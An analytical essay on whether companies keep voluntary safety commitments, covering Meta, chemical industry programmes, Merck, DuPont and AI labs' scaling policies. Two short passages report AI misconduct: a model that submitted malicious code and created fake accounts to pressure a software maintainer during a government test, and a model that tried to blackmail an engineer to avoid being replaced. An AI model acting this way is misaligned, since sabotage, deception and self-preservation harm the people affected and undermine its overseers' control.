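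Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025, corrected version) reports that, according to Meta's internal documents, people said that after a week without Facebook they felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves less with others. The plaintiffs say that Meta then called off further work and concluded internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the result. One researcher insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another employee worried that staying silent would make Meta like the tobacco companies, "doing research and knowing cigs were bad".

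Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, replied that the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed. He said the plaintiffs relied on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions" and that Meta had made real changes to protect teenagers. The documents were not public when the story appeared, so readers had only what the plaintiffs had selected from them.

Stone's objection may have some merit. People who give up Facebook know they have done so, and those who have read that it is bad for them may expect to feel better and say so. But a company that wanted to know the answer could have tried a better design, and the plaintiffs say Meta stopped investigating. It would also help to know whether Meta was as strict about the methods of studies whose results it liked.

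Another experiment from 2020 makes a useful comparison. Before that year's US election, Meta worked with outside academics on a study in which some users left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks. The academics had the final say over what they published. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, found that people who left Facebook felt slightly better than those who left for only one week, by 0.06 standard deviations. This is a small effect, but it points in the same direction as Mercury's, and the public got to read about it. The same company had studied a similar question in the same year, under different rules about who controlled publication. (Meta may have accepted those rules because it expected the project to be mainly about politics.)

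### The lawsuits in late 2026

The litigation has not settled why Meta stopped Project Mercury. According to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026), New Mexico accused Meta of knowingly damaging children's mental health and of hiding what it knew about adults sexually exploiting them through its apps. In March 2026 a jury sided with the state, with a penalty of $375 million, and in August a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million. Meta disagrees with the verdict.

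Later in August, Meta settled with most of the other states. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that a federal judge approved a $17.1 billion deal with 29 states. ABC News reports that the whole settlement covers 48 states and is worth up to $18 billion.

Private plaintiffs have won one jury verdict, for $6 million against Meta and Google, which Meta is appealing. Since then, the companies have mostly settled, according to the journalist Varsha Bansal's *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (2026). Meta and Snap settled with two teenagers shortly before opening statements in early November. More than 1,600 school districts have also filed complaints, according to *Taken for a Googley Ride* (Boninger, 2026). One of them, Breathitt County in Kentucky, settled in May, shortly before its trial.

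Settlements are not admissions of wrongdoing, and they can limit what the public learns. Sarah Gardner, a child-safety campaigner, told Bansal that Snap had settled to keep thousands of documents from becoming public. But Gregory Dickinson, a law professor, said the risk of an enormous jury award leads companies to settle even cases they might win.

More of Meta's documents became public in October 2026 anyway. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports that the company had rebuffed its own employees' efforts to study social media's effect on teenagers' health. In *It's now official, tech is the new tobacco*, the philosopher Cailin O'Connor (2026) writes that the researchers were frustrated with the lawyers who stopped these studies, and asked whether the lawyers would approve one that covered only social support and "positive outcomes". A study stopped at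 the planning stage has no result to suppress, so a count of unpublished findings would miss it.

O'Connor has argued in her research that technology companies are copying the tobacco industry's methods, so she is not a neutral reader of the documents. Some academics who work with the companies have told her that the comparison is unfair and that their friends at Meta are good people. Their friends may well be good people, but by her account Meta's lawyers overruled researchers who wanted to study the harm, so the researchers' sincerity did not determine what the public could read.

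### What AI companies hold back

Most evidence that AI companies suppress results comes from employees who spoke anonymously. In April 2025, Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris reported in the *Financial Times* that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic had to wait six months, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper should come out. One employee said the company had blocked a paper showing that its Gemini model was less capable or less safe than rivals, especially OpenAI's GPT-4.

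The same employee said that DeepMind had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT, because publishing it might have looked like retaliation. A person close to the company denied that it blocks papers on security flaws. The six-month wait looks like ordinary commercial secrecy. The Gemini paper, if the employee was right, is more like Project Mercury. But the decision on the ChatGPT paper suggests that managers wanted to avoid controversy even when the findings were bad for a competitor.

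*Wired* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy, such as lost jobs. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left the company that year, told colleagues in a parting message that his team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in a memo that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects, because it was responsible for putting AI into the world. OpenAI also said its economists study disruption as well as benefits. The reports do not identify a finished study that outsiders could ask to see, so this is weaker evidence than the filings on Project Mercury.

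### Bad news that companies publish

AI companies also publish unflattering results. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, though the institute says no harm resulted. In October, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, which called this conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

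But Anthropic could hardly have kept the incident secret, because the institute had run the test and published its own investigation in the same month. Even a purely strategic company would have published something in that position, and it might have written frankly to avoid looking evasive next to the institute's report. The assessment is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic acted from conviction, though it is still useful to readers.

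Results from a company's private tests are more informative. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported that in a fictional scenario, the model had often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Outsiders might have found this behaviour eventually, but Anthropic reported it first. The disclosure may also have helped Anthropic commercially, because a model that plots against its owners sounds powerful, and some customers want that.

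*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study done at Anthropic, reports a duller and probably more telling result. Fifty-two programmers were asked to learn an unfamiliar set of coding tools, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those with the assistant scored 50% on a test afterwards, against 67% for the others. The study is about deskilling, which AI researchers have hardly studied, and the result does not make the product sound impressive. If Anthropic had not published it, outsiders could have run a similar experiment, but they would probably not have learned that the company already had a result. Even so, this is one paper, and nobody outside the company knows how many less convenient ones it did not publish.

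### Results that are dangerous to release

A sincere company will sometimes withhold a result because publishing it could cause harm. A detailed account of how a model helped someone design a pathogen might help the next person do the same. Security researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker and wait for a repair before they publish. In 2011 a US advisory board asked two journals to leave details out of papers on experiments that had made bird flu spread between ferrets. After months of argument, both papers came out in 2012.

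Companies can also use danger as a convenient excuse for withholding information. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size or training, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Either reason might have been enough, so outsiders can't tell from the omission which mattered more to the company.

What a company leaves out is a better clue to its motives. The danger usually lies in the method, so a company worried about misuse can report that its model gave real help with a biological weapon and leave out the questions and answers. If it also hides the conclusion, which is usually the embarrassing part, it needs a further reason. Danger cannot explain why the findings of Project Mercury and the failed antidepressant trials went unpublished, since nobody could have used them to hurt anyone.

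A sincere company should also want to tell the people who can reduce the danger, such as a regulator or a rival whose product has the same flaw. Telling them confidentially would be fairly good evidence of sincerity if no law required it and the company got no credit for it. The drug companies' reports to the FDA don't qualify, because the companies needed to submit them to get their drugs approved.

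Another test is whether a company withholds flattering results as readily as unflattering ones. Suppose a company finishes 40 studies of dangerous capabilities, half of them with flattering results, and withholds ten, saying they are too dangerous to publish. If danger were unrelated to whether a result was flattering, nine or more of the ten would be unflattering less than 1% of the time. But the two may be related, since a study showing that a safeguard fails is both embarrassing to the company and useful to attackers. A fair reviewer would therefore have to compare flattering and unflattering results that were about equally dangerous.

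The more a company gives up by publishing bad news, the stronger the evidence that it is sincere. A company that only wants to look honest should prefer to publish problems that it has already fixed or that outsiders are about to discover. It has little reason to publish a problem that would drive away customers, that it doesn't yet know how to fix, and that nobody else is likely to find. A sincere company should sometimes publish such problems, as long as doing so would not put people in danger.

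Outsiders can apply these tests only if they know what the company studied, including the work it never released. Drug researchers can look this up in public registries and the FDA's files. AI companies could give an outside body a list of their safety studies before starting them, and keep the most sensitive entries confidential. A company could get around this by calling a study "product testing" and leaving it off the list. Someone would also have to follow up on missing results, because even in medicine only about a quarter of registered trials report their results, Oostrom estimates.

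## What companies do after joining a voluntary safety programme

A promise about how a factory runs is easier to check than a promise about research. Since 1987, larger US manufacturing plants have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every year, whether or not their owners belong to a safety programme. Researchers can therefore compare pollution from companies that joined Responsible Care, the chemical manufacturers' code that began in 1989, with pollution from those that didn't.

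### From Bhopal to Responsible Care

The gas leak at Union Carbide's Bhopal plant damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. King and Lenox reported in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, while unfavourable opinion rose from 40% to 58%. Only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between companies, so a careful company's reputation depended on its rivals' safety. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King quote a Dow Chemical vice-president on the lesson of Bhopal: "if another company had an accident, all of us would be hurt".

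The Chemical Manufacturers Association, founded in 1872 to protect its members from harmful regulation, launched Responsible Care in October 1989. Its roughly 180 members made most of the industry's output. The programme gave them ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices on subjects such as emergencies, pollution, process safety and how customers handle products.

The codes described what a company should do but not what it should achieve. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

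Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Until 2002 no outsider had to check these reports. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had never done so, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish each other. It relied on embarrassment at meetings of executives and on offers of help, an approach one board member described as gentle, with no force behind it.

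### Pollution at members' plants

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, using the smallest spill that a company must report to the government. That limit is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. To compare plants of different sizes fairly, they predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and its branch of the industry, then measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

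The companies in the programme in 1990 tended to be bigger, better known and more focused on chemicals than companies outside it. They also operated in dirtier branches of the industry and polluted more than similar companies in the same branch. This pattern fits both a strategic and a sincere motive for joining, since a well-known company with high emissions has the most to gain from a better reputation and also the most harm to prevent.

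Between 1990 and 1996, members improved more slowly than non-members, by about 0.045 standard deviations a year on King and Lenox's scale of relative emissions. The result was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox used fixed effects, a method that compares each company with itself over time and so removes any lasting difference between companies.

This method can estimate the programme's effect only from companies that joined or left during the period, and most did neither. Membership grew from 130 companies to 160, out of about 1,500 in the data. With this method, the estimated shortfall for companies grew to 0.070, but its standard error almost tripled. For individual plants, the shortfall shrank from 0.021 to 0.009. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about saying that the programme made members worse, but more confident that it didn't make them better.

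The industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so members could still truthfully say it was getting cleaner. But after 1990, the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and only about 2 points among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to the companies outside it. If so, comparing the two groups understates the programme's public benefit, because some of that benefit came from non-members.

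Companies also chose whether to join, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Those that found pollution hard to cut might have wanted the programme's good reputation most, and they would have improved slowly with or without it. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger dealt with this by using instruments, which are factors that make a company more likely to join but have no other effect on the plant under study. In their example, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might make membership more attractive to Dow as a whole. That would bring Dow's Louisiana plant into the programme without directly changing how much it pollutes.

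An early version of the study covered 2,735 plants. A simple comparison showed more pollution per employee at members' plants, but using the instruments removed about four-fifths of the gap. The remaining difference could have been due to chance, with a plausible range from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. The final version, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. It estimated that toxicity-weighted pollution was 15.9% higher at members' plants than at equivalent plants owned by non-members. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the gap equals three to four years of lost progress.

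Since the two versions disagree about whether there was a clear increase, the safer conclusion is that the programme did not reduce pollution. The instrumental variables could also be faulty, for instance if Dow's engineers learned something in New Jersey and used it in Louisiana. But that would make the programme look better than it was, so it can't explain an increase.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mention two reasons why membership might raise pollution, though they did not set out to explain this. Regulators may watch members less closely, and a company may treat joining as a substitute for cleaning up. The second possibility would be symbolic adoption that makes things worse, because the company would do less to clean up than if it had never joined.

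### Accidents at the same companies

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, got a very different result for accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they counted 304 accidents between 1988 and 2001 that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Members' plants had 1.59 of these accidents a year for every 100 plants, compared with 1.12 at other plants. But members may have run more dangerous plants to begin with. After using an instrumental variable to adjust for this, they estimated that the programme prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 members' plants, a reduction of 69.3%.

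They also tried matching, which compares members' plants with non-members' plants that have similar recorded characteristics. This gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or about 29% of the members' actual accident rate. The larger figure is right only if members' plants were more dangerous in ways the data don't record, which matching can't adjust for.

The larger figure may be unreliable. It is significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than researchers usually apply, and the estimate for fatal accidents could easily be due to chance. The results are also inconsistent. By these estimates, without the programme, members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents of all kinds per 100 plants each year, but 6.70 of the kinds the codes were meant to prevent. This is impossible, because the second group is part of the first. The two figures come from separate calculations,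 and the contradiction suggests that at least one is far off.

The instrument is another weakness. It is the share of a firm's toxic releases made up of certain air pollutants that the law required plants to control. A firm with a high share would have to clean up in any case, so joining should cost it little extra. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found that such firms were more likely to join, with a coefficient of 0.34. But Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2017), in *The Effects of Third Party Certification on Voluntary Self-Regulation of Accidents*, found that they were less likely to join, with a coefficient of -0.33 for the previous year's share in a similar model. The two studies used different samples and other variables, but the change in sign is still a reason not to rely heavily on the instrument.

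A modest reduction in accidents is therefore plausible, and a reduction of two-thirds is much more doubtful.

### Why accidents and not pollution?

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the contrast by who bears the losses. An explosion damages the company's own equipment, raises its insurance premiums and exposes it to lawsuits. They put the property damage alone at $26 million per accident. At that figure, a member would save about $170,000 a year per plant under the smaller estimate and nearly $780,000 under the larger one. Toxic releases mostly harm people outside the company, and the law did not regulate some of them.

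On this account, members did the profitable safety work and neglected the rest, as the strategic company in the toy model would. But this doesn't explain why they needed a programme to protect their own equipment. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's answer is that a chief executive who has to sign a safety report and face other chief executives may notice hazards that used to be left to plant managers. If they are right, the companies had been neglecting their own interests as well as other people's, and a company's interests predict its conduct less reliably than they do in the toy model.

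Their explanation also includes a difference in cost. Better management can prevent many accidents, and workers have their own reasons to cooperate, while cutting pollution often means redesigning a process or buying expensive equipment. Even a sincere company might start with the cheaper work, especially if it prevented deaths, so the difference in cost is weak evidence of motive.

A simpler explanation is that managers put the process safety code ahead of the pollution code, a possibility that Gamper-Rabindran and Finger acknowledge. The Bhopal accident led to the creation of Responsible Care, and managers would have put process safety first whether they were horrified by Bhopal or afraid that another accident like it would bring new laws.

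Differences in reporting might also explain part of the contrast. A death or three people in hospital is hard to hide, but plants report their own toxic releases. King and Lenox note that members may have been more careful or more accurate in their reports, which would make them look dirtier. Fixed effects remove this problem if the habit is constant, but not if joining the programme led a plant to start measuring leaks it used to miss. Its reported pollution would then rise even if its real pollution fell. A sincere company would be especially likely to look for such leaks.

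Self-interest fits the results, but so do these other explanations. A better test would look only at pollution, comparing releases that waste expensive raw materials with releases of worthless by-products. If members cut the wasted materials much more, and both kinds of release were similarly harmful and cost about the same to cut, self-interest would be the likely reason.

### Protecting the industry's reputation

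Barnett and King studied whether Responsible Care helped the companies themselves. They measured how the share prices of other companies in the industry changed over the five days after each of 92 accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000. Before Bhopal, an average accident lowered the share price of another company operating in the same branch of the industry by about 0.3%. The loss was about 1.1% between Bhopal and the launch of Responsible Care, and negligible after the launch.

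A company worth $10 billion that loses 1.1% of its value because of another company's accident loses $110 million. Chemical companies therefore had a financial reason to want a programme that reassured people, whether or not it cut emissions. Barnett and King think the programme worked mainly through communication. Members gave thousands of plant tours, the association spent millions on advertising, and companies helped each other respond after an accident. One city manager said after touring an Exxon plant that he no longer had his earlier fears.

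Barnett and King did not measure this communication, so their explanation is partly a guess. Investors might also have worried less because members' plants had become safer, as the accident study suggests. Memories of Bhopal were fading too, but the time since the disaster had no significant effect when Barnett and King added it to their analysis.

The programme also protected companies that hadn't joined. After 1989, accidents at members' plants did less damage to the rest of the industry, but members' share prices were no better protected than those of non-members. A purely strategic company would therefore have had reason to stay out, at least if it was too small for its absence to matter. Barnett and King leave open why companies joined anyway.

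### Was joining a choice?

Many companies never made a separate decision to join Responsible Care. The chemical industry's trade association made the programme a condition of membership, and most of the companies in it were already members. In the early version of Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's data, 89% of the yearly records for plants in the programme came from companies that had belonged to the association in 1988 and 1989, compared with 5% for plants outside it. These earlier members had joined the association for other benefits, such as lobbying, public relations and technical advice. When the association introduced the programme's codes, they could either sign or give up those benefits.

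Signing is therefore poor evidence of a company's motive, because a sincere company would have signed and so would one that had no interest in the codes but valued the lobbying. The association already had many large polluters before 1989, and King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies hurried to join afterwards, so the members' high emissions don't show that polluters joined to use the programme as cover.

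The association's own motive is clearer. According to King and Lenox, it said it wanted to improve members' environmental and safety performance, and thereby improve public opinion. The engineer who carried out the codes or the chief executive who signed the report may not have shared these aims.

Members' behaviour after joining is more informative, since nobody outside the company checked it. If members had had much more conviction than non-members, their pollution should have fallen faster, unless better reporting hid the improvement. The studies didn't find a faster fall, so membership didn't identify the companies with more conviction. Members may still have had some, but companies outside the programme may have had just as much.

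### Early and late joiners

Companies had more choice about joining Climate Challenge, a programme that ran from 1995 to 2000 and had no penalties. American electric utilities set it up with the US Department of Energy to reduce greenhouse gas emissions, and hoped to prevent climate legislation. *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) compared utilities that joined early with those that joined later and those that never joined.

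Delmas and Montes-Sancho found that early joiners cut their emissions more than non-participants did, but late joiners did not. When the researchers combined the two groups, participants did no better than non-participants. Late joiners had also invested less in environmental improvements than early joiners, and the researchers describe the late joiners' participation as symbolic.

The early joiners were under more political pressure in their states than the late joiners, depended more on regulators, were more visible and had closer ties to the trade association, so they had the most to gain from preventing a law. Under the preemption model, even a purely strategic utility in their position should have made real cuts, because a programme in which nobody cut emissions would soon have stopped persuading anyone. Cuts by the early joiners therefore do not show that they were sincere and that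 the late joiners only wanted the credit.

Late joiners could benefit from the programme's credibility without adding to it. A utility under little pressure had a weak strategic reason to cut emissions, and apparently lacked the conviction to cut them anyway. This is some evidence against strong conviction among late joiners, but it doesn't show that early joiners had any. Early joiners had also started environmental work before they signed, so some of their later reductions may have come from earlier plans.

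A 1995 German agreement made the bargain explicit. The main industry associations promised to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20% from their 1990 level by 2005. In return, Delmas and Montes-Sancho report, the government signalled that it would not introduce an energy tax. The associations' motive was clear, although individual companies could have had others.

### Safety data under threat of a testing rule

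The High Production Volume Challenge asked companies for information rather than cleaner plants. It covered about 2,800 chemicals made in or imported into the United States in amounts of at least a million pounds a year. More than 90% of them lacked some or all of the basic public data on their hazards, according to Environmental Defense Fund (2004), an American campaign group. The law made it hard for the EPA to demand the data, because the agency usually had to show that a chemical might be dangerous or that many people were exposed to it before it could order tests, and it often had very little information to go on. In 30 years it had required tests on only about 200 chemicals.

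EPA's *Status Report on the High Production Volume (HPV) Challenge Program* (2001) records that in October 1998 the agency announced a voluntary alternative together with the campaign group and two trade associations. A company could "sponsor" a chemical by promising to summarise the existing data and fill the gaps. The EPA threatened to require tests on any chemical without a sponsor after December 1, 1999, according to Environmental Defense Fund's *Companies Volunteer Early to Fill Key Data Gaps on Over 1,100 Chemicals*. More than 190 companies signed up in the first round. By the count in EPA's *Voluntary Chemical Sponsorships*, companies eventually sponsored more than 2,200 chemicals.

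They were much slower to deliver the data, which were due by the end of 2004. That November, the EPA wrote that the programme had made "outstanding progress". Denison (2007), in *High Hopes, Low Marks*, was less impressed. Two and a half years after the deadline, he found the 2,782 chemicals on the original list in this state:

| Status in July 2007 | Share of chemicals |
|---|---|
| Final data submitted | 40% |
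| First submission only | 20% |
| Sponsored, but nothing submitted | 15% |
| No sponsor | 10% |
| Exempt or removed from the list | 15% |

Denison gave the industry a B+ for sponsoring chemicals and an F for final submissions. He worked for the campaign group that had helped launch the programme, so he was a critic with a stake in its success. His grades depend on his opinions much more than his counts of missing submissions do.

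We would expect this pattern from companies that mainly wanted to avoid the testing rule. Signing up removed the immediate threat, and the EPA could do little to a sponsor who was late. The threat against companies that hadn't signed up turned out to be weak too. By 2007 the EPA had issued testing rules for only 16 of the 265 chemicals without sponsors. *No orphan left behind* (Denison and Tracy, 2012) reported that in January 2012 the EPA had still only proposed rules for the last 45.

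But delay alone doesn't show a lack of conviction. Some tests take a long time, and the EPA fell behind in reviewing the companies' plans, which delayed the final data further. The quality of the work may be better evidence. According to Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA, Industry Get Low Marks for Program to Identify Chemical Hazards*, the average grade for first submissions fell from B-plus in 2001 to C-minus in 2006. Companies may have put in less effort as a rule became less likely, although those that submitted last may have been less careful from the start.

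Companies also planned to fill fewer than 10% of the required data points with new tests. For the rest they relied on existing studies, estimates and results for similar chemicals. Denison thought they relied on these too much. Avoiding new tests saved money. It could also spare vertebrate animals, as *Animal Use and Lessons Learned in the U.S. High Production Volume Chemicals* (Bishop, Manuppello and colleagues, 2012) describes, so a company might have done it for either reason or both.

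Despite its delays, the programme produced final data for about 1,100 chemicals in nine years, though the EPA had not yet checked whether the data were complete. In 30 years, the EPA had used its legal powers to get fewer than a fifth as many chemicals tested. The public gained the programme's data even if most of the companies only wanted to avoid a rule.

The programme also allows a rough comparison of what companies did with and without that threat. Nearly 600 more chemicals passed the million-pound threshold after the launch. The EPA's ultimatum had applied to the original list, and the industry ran its own programme for the new ones. Companies sponsored about 90% of the eligible chemicals on the original list but only 40% of the new ones. The new chemicals may have had smaller producers, and companies had had less time to take them on, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the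 threat. Companies still volunteered to sponsor about 240 of the new chemicals, perhaps out of conviction, or perhaps because they already had the staff and data from the first round.

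## What happens to safety commitments when they cost market position

Summarising hazard data costs a chemical company money but seldom loses it customers to a rival. A company that delays a product or refuses a sale may lose the business to a competitor, which raises the cost, c, in the toy model. If motives matter, strategic companies should drop their safety commitments sooner than sincere ones, because they count only the reward and not the harm prevented.

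### Emissions testers with rivals nearby

New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions and sets the price of the test. Garages cannot compete by charging less, but they can attract customers by illegally passing cars that should fail. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 testing stations between 2007 and 2010. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the next year, and a regular customer can be worth thousands of dollars a year in repairs.

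Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after adjusting for the neighbourhood and for each car's model, age and mileage. Only 7% of cars failed, so each competitor turned slightly more than one in a hundred failures into passes. The average test took place at a station with 1.6 competitors nearby, so if each had the same effect, competition produced about 40,000 extra passes over the four years.

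Two comparisons suggest that the extra passes came from cheating to keep customers. The 442 stations in the sample that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, had no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of stations nearby. Cheating was also easier on cars from before the 2001 model year, because the rules let them pass with more of their self-checks incomplete. Each additional rival raised the pass rate for these older cars by 0.25 points and had almost no effect on the rate for newer ones.

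Each rival increased leniency about four times as much at stations in their first year as at established ones. But with no rivals, new stations were stricter than established ones by almost a percentage point. Bennett and colleagues estimate that new stations became more lenient than established ones only when they had five or more rivals, so newcomers were not simply less honest.

This is strong evidence that competition weakens safety practices, but it doesn't show whose practices weaken first, because nobody measured the owners' motives. A station that stayed strict might have had an owner who cared about clean air or one who feared losing the licence. The police garages might have cheated as much as the others if they had depended on customers.

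### Merck and Vioxx

Merck reacted very differently in 2000 and 2004 to signs that its painkiller Vioxx might cause heart attacks. It had begun selling Vioxx in 1999, in competition with a similar drug, Celebrex. In March 2000 it received the results of a trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients, which it had run to show that Vioxx was gentler on the stomach than naproxen, an older drug. Vioxx was gentler, but 0.4% of the patients taking it had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those taking naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen must have protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Merck was right.

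That May, Merck's research and marketing executives met and decided against a trial designed to measure the heart risk. A slide from the meeting, quoted in the *New York Times* in November 2004, read, "At present, there is no compelling marketing need for such a study," and described the "implied message" as "not favorable". Merck's scientists also doubted that the trial was feasible, since it might have needed 50,000 patients. A company sincere about safety could have hesitated for that reason, but it would not have needed a marketing reason to run the trial. However, the slide records only part of what the executives discussed.

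In 2004 Merck was testing Vioxx against a placebo to see whether it could prevent growths in the colon. Of the 1,287 patients on Vioxx, 46 had heart attacks, strokes or other clotting problems, compared with 26 of the 1,299 on the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug on September 30, within about a week of hearing the results, and its shares fell 27% that day. Vioxx sales had reached $2.5 billion the year before, and Celebrex, a competing drug, stayed on the market.

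When it withdrew Vioxx, Merck said that it could have kept selling the drug with a stronger warning, and it may have been right. The following February, advisers to the FDA voted 17 to 15 to let the drug back on the market, though ten of the advisers had consulted for companies that made such painkillers. Merck therefore gave up more than the regulator had demanded.

Conviction could explain this, but so could fear of lawsuits. The placebo trial had ruled out naproxen as an explanation, so every later heart attack would have given a patient's family a stronger case. In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle claims from people who had taken the drug before the withdrawal. Merck's general character doesn't help much in deciding between conviction and fear of lawsuits. Since 1987 it has also given away a drug against river blindness, mostly to people who could never have paid for it.

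### DuPont and CFCs

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. DuPont, the largest producer, disputed the theory but promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making the gases if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. The company set this condition in advance but did not say what evidence would be enough or who would judge it.

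The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and DuPont looked for substitutes. It largely stopped around 1981, when the new Reagan administration made further rules unlikely, and started again in 1986, after the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole made them likely. This suggests that DuPont's research depended on the threat of regulation. But scientists had also lowered their estimates of the damage in the early 1980s, which gave even a sincere company some reason to relax.

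In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve CFC production by the end of the century. Three senators reminded DuPont's chairman of the company's promise, and on March 4, 1988, he told them that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Eleven days later, a NASA-led scientific panel reported that the ozone layer had already thinned over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. On March 24, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, which brought in about $600 million a year, or 2% of its sales.

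DuPont seems to have kept its promise quickly, but it also had commercial reasons to leave the market, which James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe describe in *There's Money in the Air* (1997). The original CFC patents had expired long before, and the gases had become cheap commodities. Substitutes would cost several times as much, so few customers would buy them while CFCs were legal. A treaty would create a market for the substitutes, and DuPont could patent new ways of making them. A treaty would also bind European producers, unlike the American ban of 1978. This was still a gamble, because DuPont had no finished substitute in 1986 and the British company ICI was working on the same chemicals.

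The Montreal Protocol applied to DuPont's rivals too, so DuPont never had to choose between its promise about CFCs and its place in the market. Its exit from CFCs is therefore weak evidence of what it would have done if its rivals had been free to keep selling them.

### What AI companies promised about pausing

AI companies have written down what they would do if rivals were less careful, and Anthropic has changed its answer twice. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets levels of safeguards, with stricter levels for more dangerous models. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic called this commitment perhaps the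 most notable part of the policy and stressed that it was unilateral.

In a footnote to its 2023 policy, Anthropic wrote that it would not excuse a dangerous model on the grounds that other companies' models were just as dangerous, because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". The only exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state bringing the world close to catastrophe, and Anthropic would have to consult governments first.

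By May 2025 a different footnote allowed Anthropic to take rivals into account. Anthropic still promised to pause training if a model needed better security than the company had. But it said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to cross a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world. If Anthropic did so, it would publicly acknowledge the overall danger and urge the US government to regulate.

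The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24 and dropped the general promise to pause. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company now promises to delay its most capable models in only two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, and Anthropic has yet to match them.

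This leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is the situation that most people worry about. Anthropic also promises no delay when it can't tell which situation it is in. (In April 2026 Anthropic added that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but that is true of any company.)

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the provision allowing adjustments. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the framework was still the foundation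 of its approach.

| Policy | What the company may do if a rival is careless |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Lower its safeguards, while acknowledging the risk and pressing for regulation |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Adjust its requirements after meeting stated conditions |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Continue, unless it has a clear lead |

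### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to provide, since RAND had reported that the highest level of security for models was "currently not possible". Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

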